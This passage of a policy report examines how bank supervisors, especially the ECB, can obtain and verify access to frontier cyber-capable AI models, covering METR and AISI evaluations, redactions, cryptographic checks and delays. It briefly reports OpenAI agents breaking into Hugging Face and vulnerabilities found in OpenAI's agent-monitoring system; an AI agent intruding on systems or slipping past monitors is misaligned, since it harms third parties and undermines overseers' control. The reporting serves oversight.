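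A government institute does not need a developer's money, but it answers to a government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the American centre, apparently now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The request does not show that anyone has altered a finding. But the US government has commercial and military reasons to care how dangerous American and Chinese models look, and a European supervisor cannot see whether those reasons influenced what the centre tested or published.

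Access can also be uneven within one country. AISI had Mythos Preview in April, yet Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said at the end of May that British banks had still not worked out access. In the United States, the largest banks had the model and the Fed did not. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, apparently did have it. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported in May, citing an unnamed source, that the OCC was running its own trial.

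If so, the OCC would have been an especially convenient intermediary for the Fed, because the two agencies supervise many of the same banking groups and the OCC would know which findings matter to a bank. It is unclear how much the OCC passed on.

### METR and other independent evaluators

The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside evaluation of a developer's systems and practices, together with verification of its safety and security claims. Both depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. METR has probably come closest to such access, but some of its investigations have been very limited.

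After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in METR. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The ban on queries was probably the most damaging of these limits, because it is hard to explain a model's behaviour without putting the model back in a similar situation.

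Anthropic gave METR much more access. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had been made and to say whether its findings depended on them, which at least lets readers see how much they have to take on trust.

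More access seems to have made METR's reports harder to check. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI redacted material such as longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist, and METR's Lucas Sato said none of the redactions affected the conclusions. A tester who sees a developer's most valuable secrets, rather than only what the public could see, will base conclusions on material that has to be redacted. More access is still worth this drawback if the overseer has reason to trust the tester's judgement.

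METR has sometimes used its access to disagree with the developer. It read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Dependence on the next invitation

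METR has described how the need for good relations with developers affects its work. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Companies could not block the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

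METR also acknowledged that its working relationships influenced which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. Each of these decisions is reasonable by itself, but they all benefit the developer, so a supervisor should expect METR's reports to be slightly more favourable than its private opinion.

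Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also argued that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small, that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that the free tokens it receives are worth a lot of money.

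The point about authority seems right to me to be decisive against the comparison, though not against using METR's findings.

The argument about money is weaker. METR accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It receives funding from AISI, among others, and a little income from a contract with the EU AI Office. METR's *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million over six months, so it could probably buy its own tokens, though it could not buy access to an unreleased model.

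Publication rights were still in dispute in the autumn. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that embedded evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, which would protect secrets but might discourage other employees from speaking frankly.

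On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

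Developers' fear of leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its public-model accounts in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's precautions against leaks may also keep overseers from knowing that there is a finding to ask for. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know about work on a non-public model, and that they refer to it by a codename.

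METR and bank supervisors also focus on different risks. METR mainly studies whether developers could lose control of their own AI agents, and does much less work on what a criminal could do with one. A bank supervisor can learn a good deal from METR about how far to trust a developer, but would need another tester to estimate how strong a criminal's attack could be.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

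Outside evaluators depend on a developer's employees to explain what the evaluators are looking at. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute that followed was partly about conversations between employees and outside evaluators.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the dismissed researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. The researchers accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to Korbak, OpenAI said it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken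 care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported more details on 22 October, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

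OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to share information with evaluators can still break a rule about how to share it. Either way, other employees now have reason to tell METR less, which would limit what METR can report. A developer and an evaluator could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, which employees may discuss what and over which channel.

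Evaluators' reports can also contain claims that only the developer has checked. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks in July and August testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR it had patched those affecting its live systems. METR said it had not evaluated that claim, a caveat that a one-line summary could easily omit.

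### Banks and security firms

Banks with early access can test Mythos on the systems their supervisors care about. By May, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs had all formed secretive teams to work with it, according to Noonan and colleagues. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, thought hundreds of people at the bank were working on the problem full time. AISI is unlikely to match that effort on any one company's software.

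A supervisor can ask a bank for its findings without first negotiating with the developer, although it is not public whether Anthropic's terms limit what banks may share. Even the ECB might have been able to get findings this way in April, because it directly supervises the euro-area subsidiaries of several large American banks. The parent companies probably held most of the findings, so the ECB might have needed help from American supervisors to get them.

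The Fed and the OCC meanwhile paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems. Sources told Noonan and colleagues that examiners were still discussing cyber risks with the banks and that the delay did not mean less oversight. Supervisors may still have received less evidence, because a bank must produce records for an examination but can choose what to bring up in a conversation.

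A bank's results depend on its systems as well as on the model. If Mythos finds few flaws at one bank, the bank may have excellent code, or its team may have used the model badly. A supervisor could partly separate these explanations by asking several banks to run both Mythos and an older model on the same code, with the same staff time and budget. Flaws that both models find mainly reflect the bank, while flaws that only Mythos finds help show how much attackers would gain from using Mythos.

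Banks also have reasons to distort their reports. A bank that fears a penalty may understate its weaknesses, and one that wants more time to fix them may exaggerate them. Security firms usually gain when the threat looks bigger. Kutler and Weldon mention that Synack, which sells security testing, had launched a "Glasswing-Readiness Assessment", and quote its co-founder's warning that every weak point is now a viable way in.

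### Submitting a test and receiving only the results

A supervisor may want to know something that no intermediary has tested, such as whether Mythos can get from a bank's office network into its payment system. The supervisor could write the test itself and have the developer, or a tester with access, run it.

The supervisor would first set everything that affects the score, including the harness, the token limit, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards and the definition of success. It would then send the testers the simulated network and the scoring program, and get back the number of successes. It should also ask for the cause of each failure, since a failure doesn't always mean the model lacks the skill.

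In a simple version of this, ExploitGym obtained its results for Mythos Preview in collaboration with Anthropic. A supervisor could ask for the same arrangement, but the developer would see the test and could train later models on it, so those models would need new tests. The supervisor should also invent the network used in the test, because a realistic copy of a bank's systems would be dangerous if it leaked.

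Goyal and colleagues studied how access to a model's internal workings, the number of queries and computing power affect how much an auditor can learn. In one simulated audit, which estimated how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people, more queries and computing power helped more than internal access. A hacking test also measures what a model does, so its results alone may be enough if they are genuine.

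In another simulated audit, the auditor saw a query and a reported response, and had to decide whether the response was real or the developer had substituted the model's response to a different input. Internal access was decisive, and access to the layers nearest the input helped most. The experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, so its numbers will not apply to a model like Mythos. But it suggests that an overseer who receives only results would struggle to notice that someone had changed them.

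### Proving which model was run

To trust a score from a test it did not run, the overseer needs evidence that the developer used the right weights, that the answers came from those weights, and that the developer kept to the agreed settings.

The developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, a short code computed from the file that holds them. Changing even one weight would change the code, so anyone able to check the file against the hash could detect a later swap. But the hash does not show that this file produced the answers.

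Confidential computing can supply that link. Some chips run a program in a sealed part of the machine and sign a hash of what they loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The overseer compares this hash with the published one. The sealed part can also hide the test from the developer and the weights from the overseer. Nvidia has sold data-centre chips with this feature since its H100. The overseer still has to trust the chipmaker and whoever has physical access to the machines. For a cyber range, the overseer would also need proof that the simulated network and harness were the agreed ones.

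A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. It proves mathematically that an answer came from the weights with a given hash, and it reveals nothing else about them. However, these proofs are slow to generate. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. An attack on a cyber range can involve a thousand or more such runs. A thousand proofs at that speed would take over ten days, and Mythos is probably far larger than the model zkLLM was proving. There is no public evidence that a developer has used either method to let an outsider test a Mythos model.

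Until one does, spot checks by an intermediary are more practical. The developer would keep full records of every attempt, and a body with access to the same checkpoint, such as AISI, would rerun a random sample. If the developer had altered a fraction *f* of the results and a rerun always exposed an alteration, the chance that *m* checks would find at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

With 30 checks, the chance of finding at least one altered result is 96% if the developer altered a tenth of the results, but only 45% if it altered 2%. Altering 2% matters less, because it cannot move the overall success rate by more than two percentage points. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so either the developer would also have to record the random numbers used to generate each answer, or the intermediary would have to repeat each attempt several times and compare success rates.

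## Access that comes late or can be withdrawn

An overseer that cannot get a model at launch may still get it later. According to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, and by then Anthropic had a newer version. ENISA could learn a great deal about Mythos 5, but that model was no longer the most capable.

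### What a delay costs

How much this matters depends on how fast models improve. In February 2026 AISI estimated that their ability at cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months. What doubles is the length of the tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. If an overseer gets a model *d* months late and the doubling time is *T* months, the best models will meanwhile have improved by a factor of

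2^(*d*/*T*).

If the length of tasks that the best models can do doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 during a three-month delay and about 2.8 during a seven-month delay. If the best model in June could reliably do one-hour tasks, then on this trend the best model in September could reliably do tasks of a little over an hour and a half. Nobody knows how much more damage an attacker can do with a model that handles tasks 1.6 times as long.

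To make the estimate, AISI first worked out how long a human expert would need for each task in its suite of isolated hacking challenges. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. It then used each model's results to calculate the task length at which that model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Finally, it fitted an exponential curve to the task lengths of the best models at each date since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared.

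The curve is based on few models, although leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The limit of 2.5 million tokens per task is a bigger problem. Recent models gain more than older ones from a larger token budget, so the limit probably makes progress look slower than it was.

The estimate also went out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. Three months later its estimate was 4.7 months, and in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI would not say whether this was a one-off jump or a new, faster trend, and its task suite is too easy to settle the question. The longest task takes an expert only 12 hours, and GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Mythos Preview on the long tasks. Without the token limit, AISI cannot calculate a task length for these models.

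Other estimates are in the same range. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measured tasks that models complete half the time, a lower success rate than AISI used. AISI calculated from METR's data that the length of software tasks in general that models can complete doubles every 4.2 months, or every 4.0 months if Mythos Preview is included.

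| Estimate | Doubling time | 3 months late | 5 months late | 7 months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| METR's software tasks | 4.2 months | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

For a three-month delay, it hardly matters which estimate is right. It matters more that the formula assumes steady growth, while models improve in jumps as developers release new ones. A three-month delay doesn't set an overseer back if no better model comes out in that time, but it does so considerably if one like Mythos Preview is released. Epoch AI put that model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, so an overseer whose three-month wait spanned a similar release would fall behind by roughly ten months of ordinary progress, or a factor of 4.4.

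A sharper example is the Zero Energy range, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, succeeded in every completed run. An overseer that had just tested GPT-5.6 Sol on that network would have accurately reported that the model could not break in, but the report would have become a poor guide to the threat once the next model came out. About two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9.

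Late access to one model matters less if another that is nearly as good is already on sale. XBOW, a company that attacks its customers' systems to find weaknesses, had ten experts test Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. But XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. A supervisor waiting for Mythos Preview could therefore have learned a good deal from GPT-5.5, at least about finding flaws.

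### Whether progress has sped up again

In November, OpenAI published figures that seemed to show a much larger acceleration. They give the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on text from its own code. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

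If cyber ability had sped up by the same factor, it would be doubling about every three weeks and would grow more than 20-fold during a three-month delay. Tests of what models can do give no evidence of such a large speed-up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two general measures of ability, ECI and MCI, did not break from their trends when the loss did. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more than one token. If so, a model could become much better at predicting text without improving as much on tests that let it write at length.

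The fall in loss may also have a more mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argued, without claiming to be sure, that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that the figures show it applying two years of accumulated research at once. This fits the timing, and data from one company cannot rule it out. Kaplan also pointed out that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Much of a model's skill at hacking may come from that stage.

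The earlier acceleration is better supported. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A doubling time of about four months therefore seems a reasonable working figure for a supervisor, though it will probably not predict jumps like the one in April.

Loss figures could still give an overseer early warning. Kaplan writes that developers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If a developer shared the figure in confidence when pretraining ended, an overseer could learn of a likely jump in capability before anyone outside the company had used the model.

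### Two versions of Mythos Preview

A model can also improve while keeping the same name. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 in April. It also finished Cooling Tower, which the April checkpoint had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The two ranges together give stronger evidence of an improvement than The Last Ones alone. The newer checkpoint had 9 of the 12 successes across both. If the checkpoints were equally good, and if the April one also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, the newer one would get at least 9 of the 12 only about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

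Anthropic gave the newer checkpoint to its partners too, according to The Decoder. So "access to Mythos Preview" meant something different in May than in April, and a supervisor comparing a bank's results with AISI's would need to know which checkpoint each had used. An agreement that gives an overseer one fixed version will go out of date even if the developer releases nothing. If the developer instead replaces that version with each update without saying so, the overseer cannot tell whether a change in its scores comes from the model or from its own tests. The overseer therefore needs both the current checkpoint and the older one.

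### Why the public version is a poor guide

While an overseer waits for access, it can open an ordinary account and test the public version. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) explains that in June Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted users. Since July, Fable 5 has passed requests that trigger its security controls to the older Opus 4.8, so the responses to those requests don't show how Mythos 5 would respond.

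Suppose the controls divert half the tasks in a test from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8, and that Mythos 5 would solve 80% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 would solve 40%. The overseer would see a 60% success rate and might conclude that the new model was only modestly better than the old one. In practice the error is likely to be larger, because the controls divert the requests that look most like attacks, which are the ones the overseer cares about. In a long attack, one refusal or weak answer can end the run. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's filters completely stopped GPT-5.5 under ordinary prompting.

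Testing the public version shows what someone with an ordinary account can do without bypassing the safeguards, which a supervisor may also want to know. A test with safeguards disabled, like AISI's on Zero Energy, is a better guide to what an attacker who has bypassed them can do. AISI warned that those results do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

An overseer given special access may still be testing a model with its safeguards on. The Next Web pointed out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA is testing.

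### What late access is still good for

The strongest argument for accepting access to a model months late is that the overseer can check its earlier estimates. Suppose that in April an overseer used an open-weight stand-in to estimate that a model it could not run would solve 20% of a set of tasks. In September the overseer gets access, and the model solves 50%. The estimated odds were 0.25 and the true odds are 1, so the method gave odds four times too low. If the same method gives 30% for the next model the overseer cannot run, the overseer can multiply the odds by four, which raises the estimate to 63%.

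One comparison is weak evidence, because the error may be specific to that model. After several comparisons, the supervisor would know the typical error and how much it varies. An overseer can check a developer's system card or a tester's report in the same way, by repeating some of the tests.

An overseer that gets access late can use it to check its estimate of a model's abilities only if it wrote the estimate down before testing and tests the same version of the model. If the supervisor had estimated what the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview could do and then tested the May one, it would mistake the model's improvement for an error in its method. The terms of access may also rule out the test. ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence, and it is unclear whether that would let it run the model against a simulated bank to see how well it attacks.

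Late access can also be useful in itself if it comes before criminals can get a comparable model. Those without access to a restricted model have to wait for an open-weight model to match it, which has lately taken about five months. ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, after a three-month delay. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable, on 4 November. ENISA therefore had nearly eight weeks to study that level of ability before anyone could download a comparable model.

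However, an overseer cannot use late results to set expectations that were due earlier. The ECB asked banks for action plans in July, so anything ENISA found in September could have helped the ECB judge the plans but not shape the request.

### When access ends

The developer of a closed-weight model can switch it off, or a government can force the developer to, as happened with Mythos 5 in June. The overseer then keeps its records but cannot repeat a test or follow up an odd result. It is therefore sensible to run the most important tests first, and to run the same tests on an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw access to it.

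Accounts differ on why Washington acted in June. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) says the government cited a claimed jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards). Euronews (2026) links the controls to reports by American security agencies that Mythos could find exploitable flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours. The reason matters for predicting the next withdrawal, because a developer can fix a jailbreak, but if the government acted because of the model's ability, it will have the same reason to act on every stronger model.

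In July 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole, warned in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* that EU institutions could not assume early access to future models. It thought other countries might permanently class such models as dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and control their export as they once did with encryption.

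### Legal rights to a model

The European Commission has the clearest legal right to test a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission can request information, request access to the model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce risks. It can also impose fines, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 92 of the Act allows it to appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

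The Next Web seems wrong to call ENISA's tests one of the first examples of this system at work and to cite Article 55 of the Act. Article 55 sets out duties for developers. ENISA seems to have got Mythos 5 by agreement, since the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic, according to Techzine. The Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary, so its new powers may have helped the talks, but nothing public shows that it has formally used them to get a model.

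A bank supervisor would benefit only indirectly from the Commission's power under the Act. The Commission can use that power to check compliance with the Act and investigate systemic risks, but the ECB would have to ask it for the findings. It is also uncertain whether the Act covers a model that Anthropic offers only to selected partners. The ESRB interprets the Act as covering models whose output people use in the EU, but the ESRB does not decide this.

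An American export ban would be harder to overcome. If the US government forbids a developer to let foreigners use a model, the developer cannot give the Commission access without breaking American law. The Commission could fine the company or order the model off the European market, but neither would give it access to the model.

DORA gives financial supervisors powers over financial firms and the technology suppliers those firms depend on. European authorities can designate a supplier as critical, and may then demand information from it, inspect its premises and make recommendations. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

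DORA leaves a gap because a model can endanger banks that don't use it. The authorities designate suppliers largely according to how much the financial system relies on them, so they are unlikely to designate the developer of a restricted model that few European banks can use, even though attackers with a similar model could threaten all European banks. If many banks came to depend on Claude, the authorities could designate Anthropic, but they would still be overseeing whether its service to banks was reliable and secure. Measuring how well Mythos breaks into networks would stretch those powers.

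DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, but the registers may not show which banks would suffer if a developer withdrew a model. The ESRB notes that some firms are exempt and that the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain. For example, a bank's register might not show that a security product it bought depends on an American model.

Britain and the United States have similar gaps. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI get models because developers agree to provide them. British regulators have powers over suppliers that the Treasury has designated as critical to finance, and American bank regulators can examine companies that perform services for banks. In both countries, these powers depend on what the supplier does for financial firms. The American government has shown that it can stop a developer from sharing a model, but this did not give the Fed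 access to one.

### The Commission's action plan

The Commission adopted its action plan on 7 July, a week after Washington lifted the export controls. It complained that developers often use undisclosed criteria to decide who gets access. It proposed working with ENISA to produce, by the end of 2026, a "European Blueprint for structured access" to models with advanced cyber abilities.

The Blueprint is to set out which organisations should qualify for access and what security they need. It should cover EU institutions and national authorities, among others, so the ECB could qualify. Developers would tell European bodies early about planned access schemes, and organisations that had used a model would share what they learned. The Commission also wants the Blueprint to set out what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access.

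Advance notice may be the most useful of these ideas. An overseer that learns of a model a month before its release can prepare its tests and negotiate the terms, which caused much of the delay with Mythos. But the Blueprint will be guidance and will place no new obligations on developers, so a developer could still refuse to follow it. The Record reported that the action plan as a whole has no legal force, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said no new legislation would accompany it.

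The plan also includes a European capacity for evaluating models, which must cover cybersecurity. Most of the leading external evaluators that test models before release are based outside the EU. The Commission will invite bids to set up the new capacity and expects it to be "operational in 2027". It would test models and their safety measures, and its findings could reach the AI Office, because developers that follow the EU's code of practice must hand over any external evaluations they have. That might eventually help the ECB, if the AI Office passes the findings on, but it will come too late for the plans that banks submitted in October.

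Also by the end of 2026, ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are to build a secure platform for cybersecurity teams, where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can try out models. Participants will bring their own access keys and pay their own costs. An authority that no developer has given access could therefore run only open-weight models there.

By early December, less than four weeks before the deadline, there was no sign that the Blueprint had been published. An "industrial AI blueprint" that appeared on 30 November is a different document. It is not publicly known whether the testing platform is running.

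## Setting expectations without knowing the attacker's strength

By July 2026 the ECB had to tell banks how to prepare for models like Mythos, but nothing public suggests it had ever run one. How much this mattered depended on how it worded its demands.

### Three ways to write a requirement

A supervisor can name an attack that a bank must withstand, such as one by an intruder who can turn a newly published security fix into a working exploit within a day. It can name an outcome the bank must achieve, such as installing critical updates within three days or restoring payments within four hours. Or it can require the bank to assume that intruders will get past its outer defences and to limit the damage they can do from there.

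| Requirement | What the supervisor needs to know about attackers | What happens if it guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withstand a named attack | How strong they are now and will be when the rule applies | Banks prepare for a weaker attacker than the real one |
| Install updates within a set time | How quickly they exploit a published flaw | The deadline is too late, or needlessly short |
| Restore a service within a set time | Whether they can destroy the backups too | The bank meets the target in an exercise but not in an attack |
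| Assume the outer defences fail | How fast they move inside a network | Inner barriers hold them up for less time than planned |

A requirement that names an attack takes the most knowledge of the model to write, and the next release can make it obsolete. A bank that had prepared in August for an attacker using GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to worry about GPT-6 Astra from September, because the newer model succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy range, where the older one had failed.

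A patching deadline takes less knowledge, but still some. Suppose that attackers need a random time to exploit a flaw once it is public, exponentially distributed with a mean of *m* days, and that a bank installs the fix after *t* days. The chance that attackers are ready before the bank has fixed the flaw is

1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

If attackers need 60 days on average to exploit a flaw and a bank takes 30 days to install the fix, the chance that they exploit it before the bank fixes it is 39%. If AI cuts the attackers' average to 5 days, the chance rises to 99.8%, and the bank would have to install the fix within two and a half days to bring it back to 39%. The chance depends only on the ratio of the two times, so a supervisor who thinks attackers need twice as long as they do will set a deadline twice as long as it should be.

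Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has shortened markedly in recent years. They also found a sharp rise in attacks that use a flaw on or before the day it becomes public. Patching deadlines cannot prevent attacks that happen before a patch exists.

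Recovery deadlines depend mainly on how long the bank's customers can manage without a service. If people can go without card payments for a day but not for a week, that is true whichever model the attacker used. The supervisor still has to ask whether an attacker could reach the backups, because a bank that expects to restore its systems from clean copies may not have any.

A supervisor can tell banks to assume an intrusion will happen without knowing how likely one is. Suppose an intrusion would cost a bank €500 million and barriers inside its network would cut this to €250 million. The barriers halve the expected loss whether the chance of an intrusion is 1% a year or 20%. However, if they cost €10 million a year, they pay for themselves only when that chance is above 4%. So the supervisor can be confident that barriers help without knowing much about the model, but it needs an estimate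 of the threat to decide how much banks should spend on them.

It also helps to know how fast an intruder moves once inside. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine to others on the network. A bank whose security team needs an hour to react will usually be too late. Published tests are fairly useful here because The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, starts with the model already inside.

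### The ECB's letter of 7 July

The ECB mostly relied on banks assuming a break-in and left the numbers to them. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) is a letter to the chief executive of every bank that the ECB supervises directly. These banks include the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). All four parent companies had been using Mythos Preview since April. Buch asked the same of their European units as of banks that had never had access to the model.

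Buch described the faster attacks as a long-term shift, not "a risk tied to any single tool", and named no model. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, has mentioned Mythos, GPT-5.5 and Microsoft's MDASH in its warnings, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*. Because the ECB's letter named no models, it did not become outdated when GPT-6 Astra arrived two months later. The ECB also avoided having to state how strong Mythos was, which it could not have done.

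An annex sets out six areas for banks to cover, the first four of them in the short term:

- Exposed systems: list all hardware and software, including open-source components, and reduce and monitor whatever faces the internet.
- Patching: prepare for more frequent and larger batches of updates, with enough staff to install them and procedures for emergency changes.
- Detection: watch logs and network traffic more closely, particularly around critical systems.
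- Governance: check that budgets, staffing, training and suppliers are up to the task.
- Layered defences: divide the network into sections, keep verifying users and devices, and replace outdated technology.
- Recovery: test backups and crisis plans, including against very fast attacks, destructive attacks and the loss of a cloud provider.

Under layered defences, Buch wrote that a prudent bank "assumes that perimeter defences will be breached". This advice depends least on knowing the attacker, so its place among the longer-term measures is a little odd. It is probably there because a large bank needs years to rebuild its network. Until then, the bank has to rely more on fast patching, and how fast it must patch depends heavily on what attackers can do.

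The letter sets no maximum time for installing a fix or restoring a service. Buch asked banks to review their own metrics and limits, including how often they patch. Each bank therefore had to guess how quickly attackers would strike, and most banks probably knew no more about Mythos than the ECB did.

The ECB can compare those guesses without the model. If one bank plans to fix exposed servers in two days and a similar bank plans to take three weeks, the ECB can ask why. It said it would analyse all the plans together and share its conclusions with the banks. But if every bank underestimated attackers' speed, all the plans would contain the same mistake and comparing them would not reveal it.

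Banks had until 31 October to send their joint supervisory team a plan with measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. Buch also told them to deal promptly with weaknesses that supervisors had already found in inspections and in the 2024 stress test. This was probably the safest demand in the letter, because the ECB had already identified deficiencies at most banks.

In return, the ECB gave banks some relief. It moved its annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027, and said it might adjust inspections and other work case by case. It might, for example, give a bank more time to address earlier findings, particularly those outside the focus areas that would tie up the same technology staff. Because of the postponement, the ECB will have to wait five more months for a standard comparison of what banks have in place. Banks' action plans don't replace that comparison,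 because they show what each bank intends to do.

### What the ECB has said about the plans

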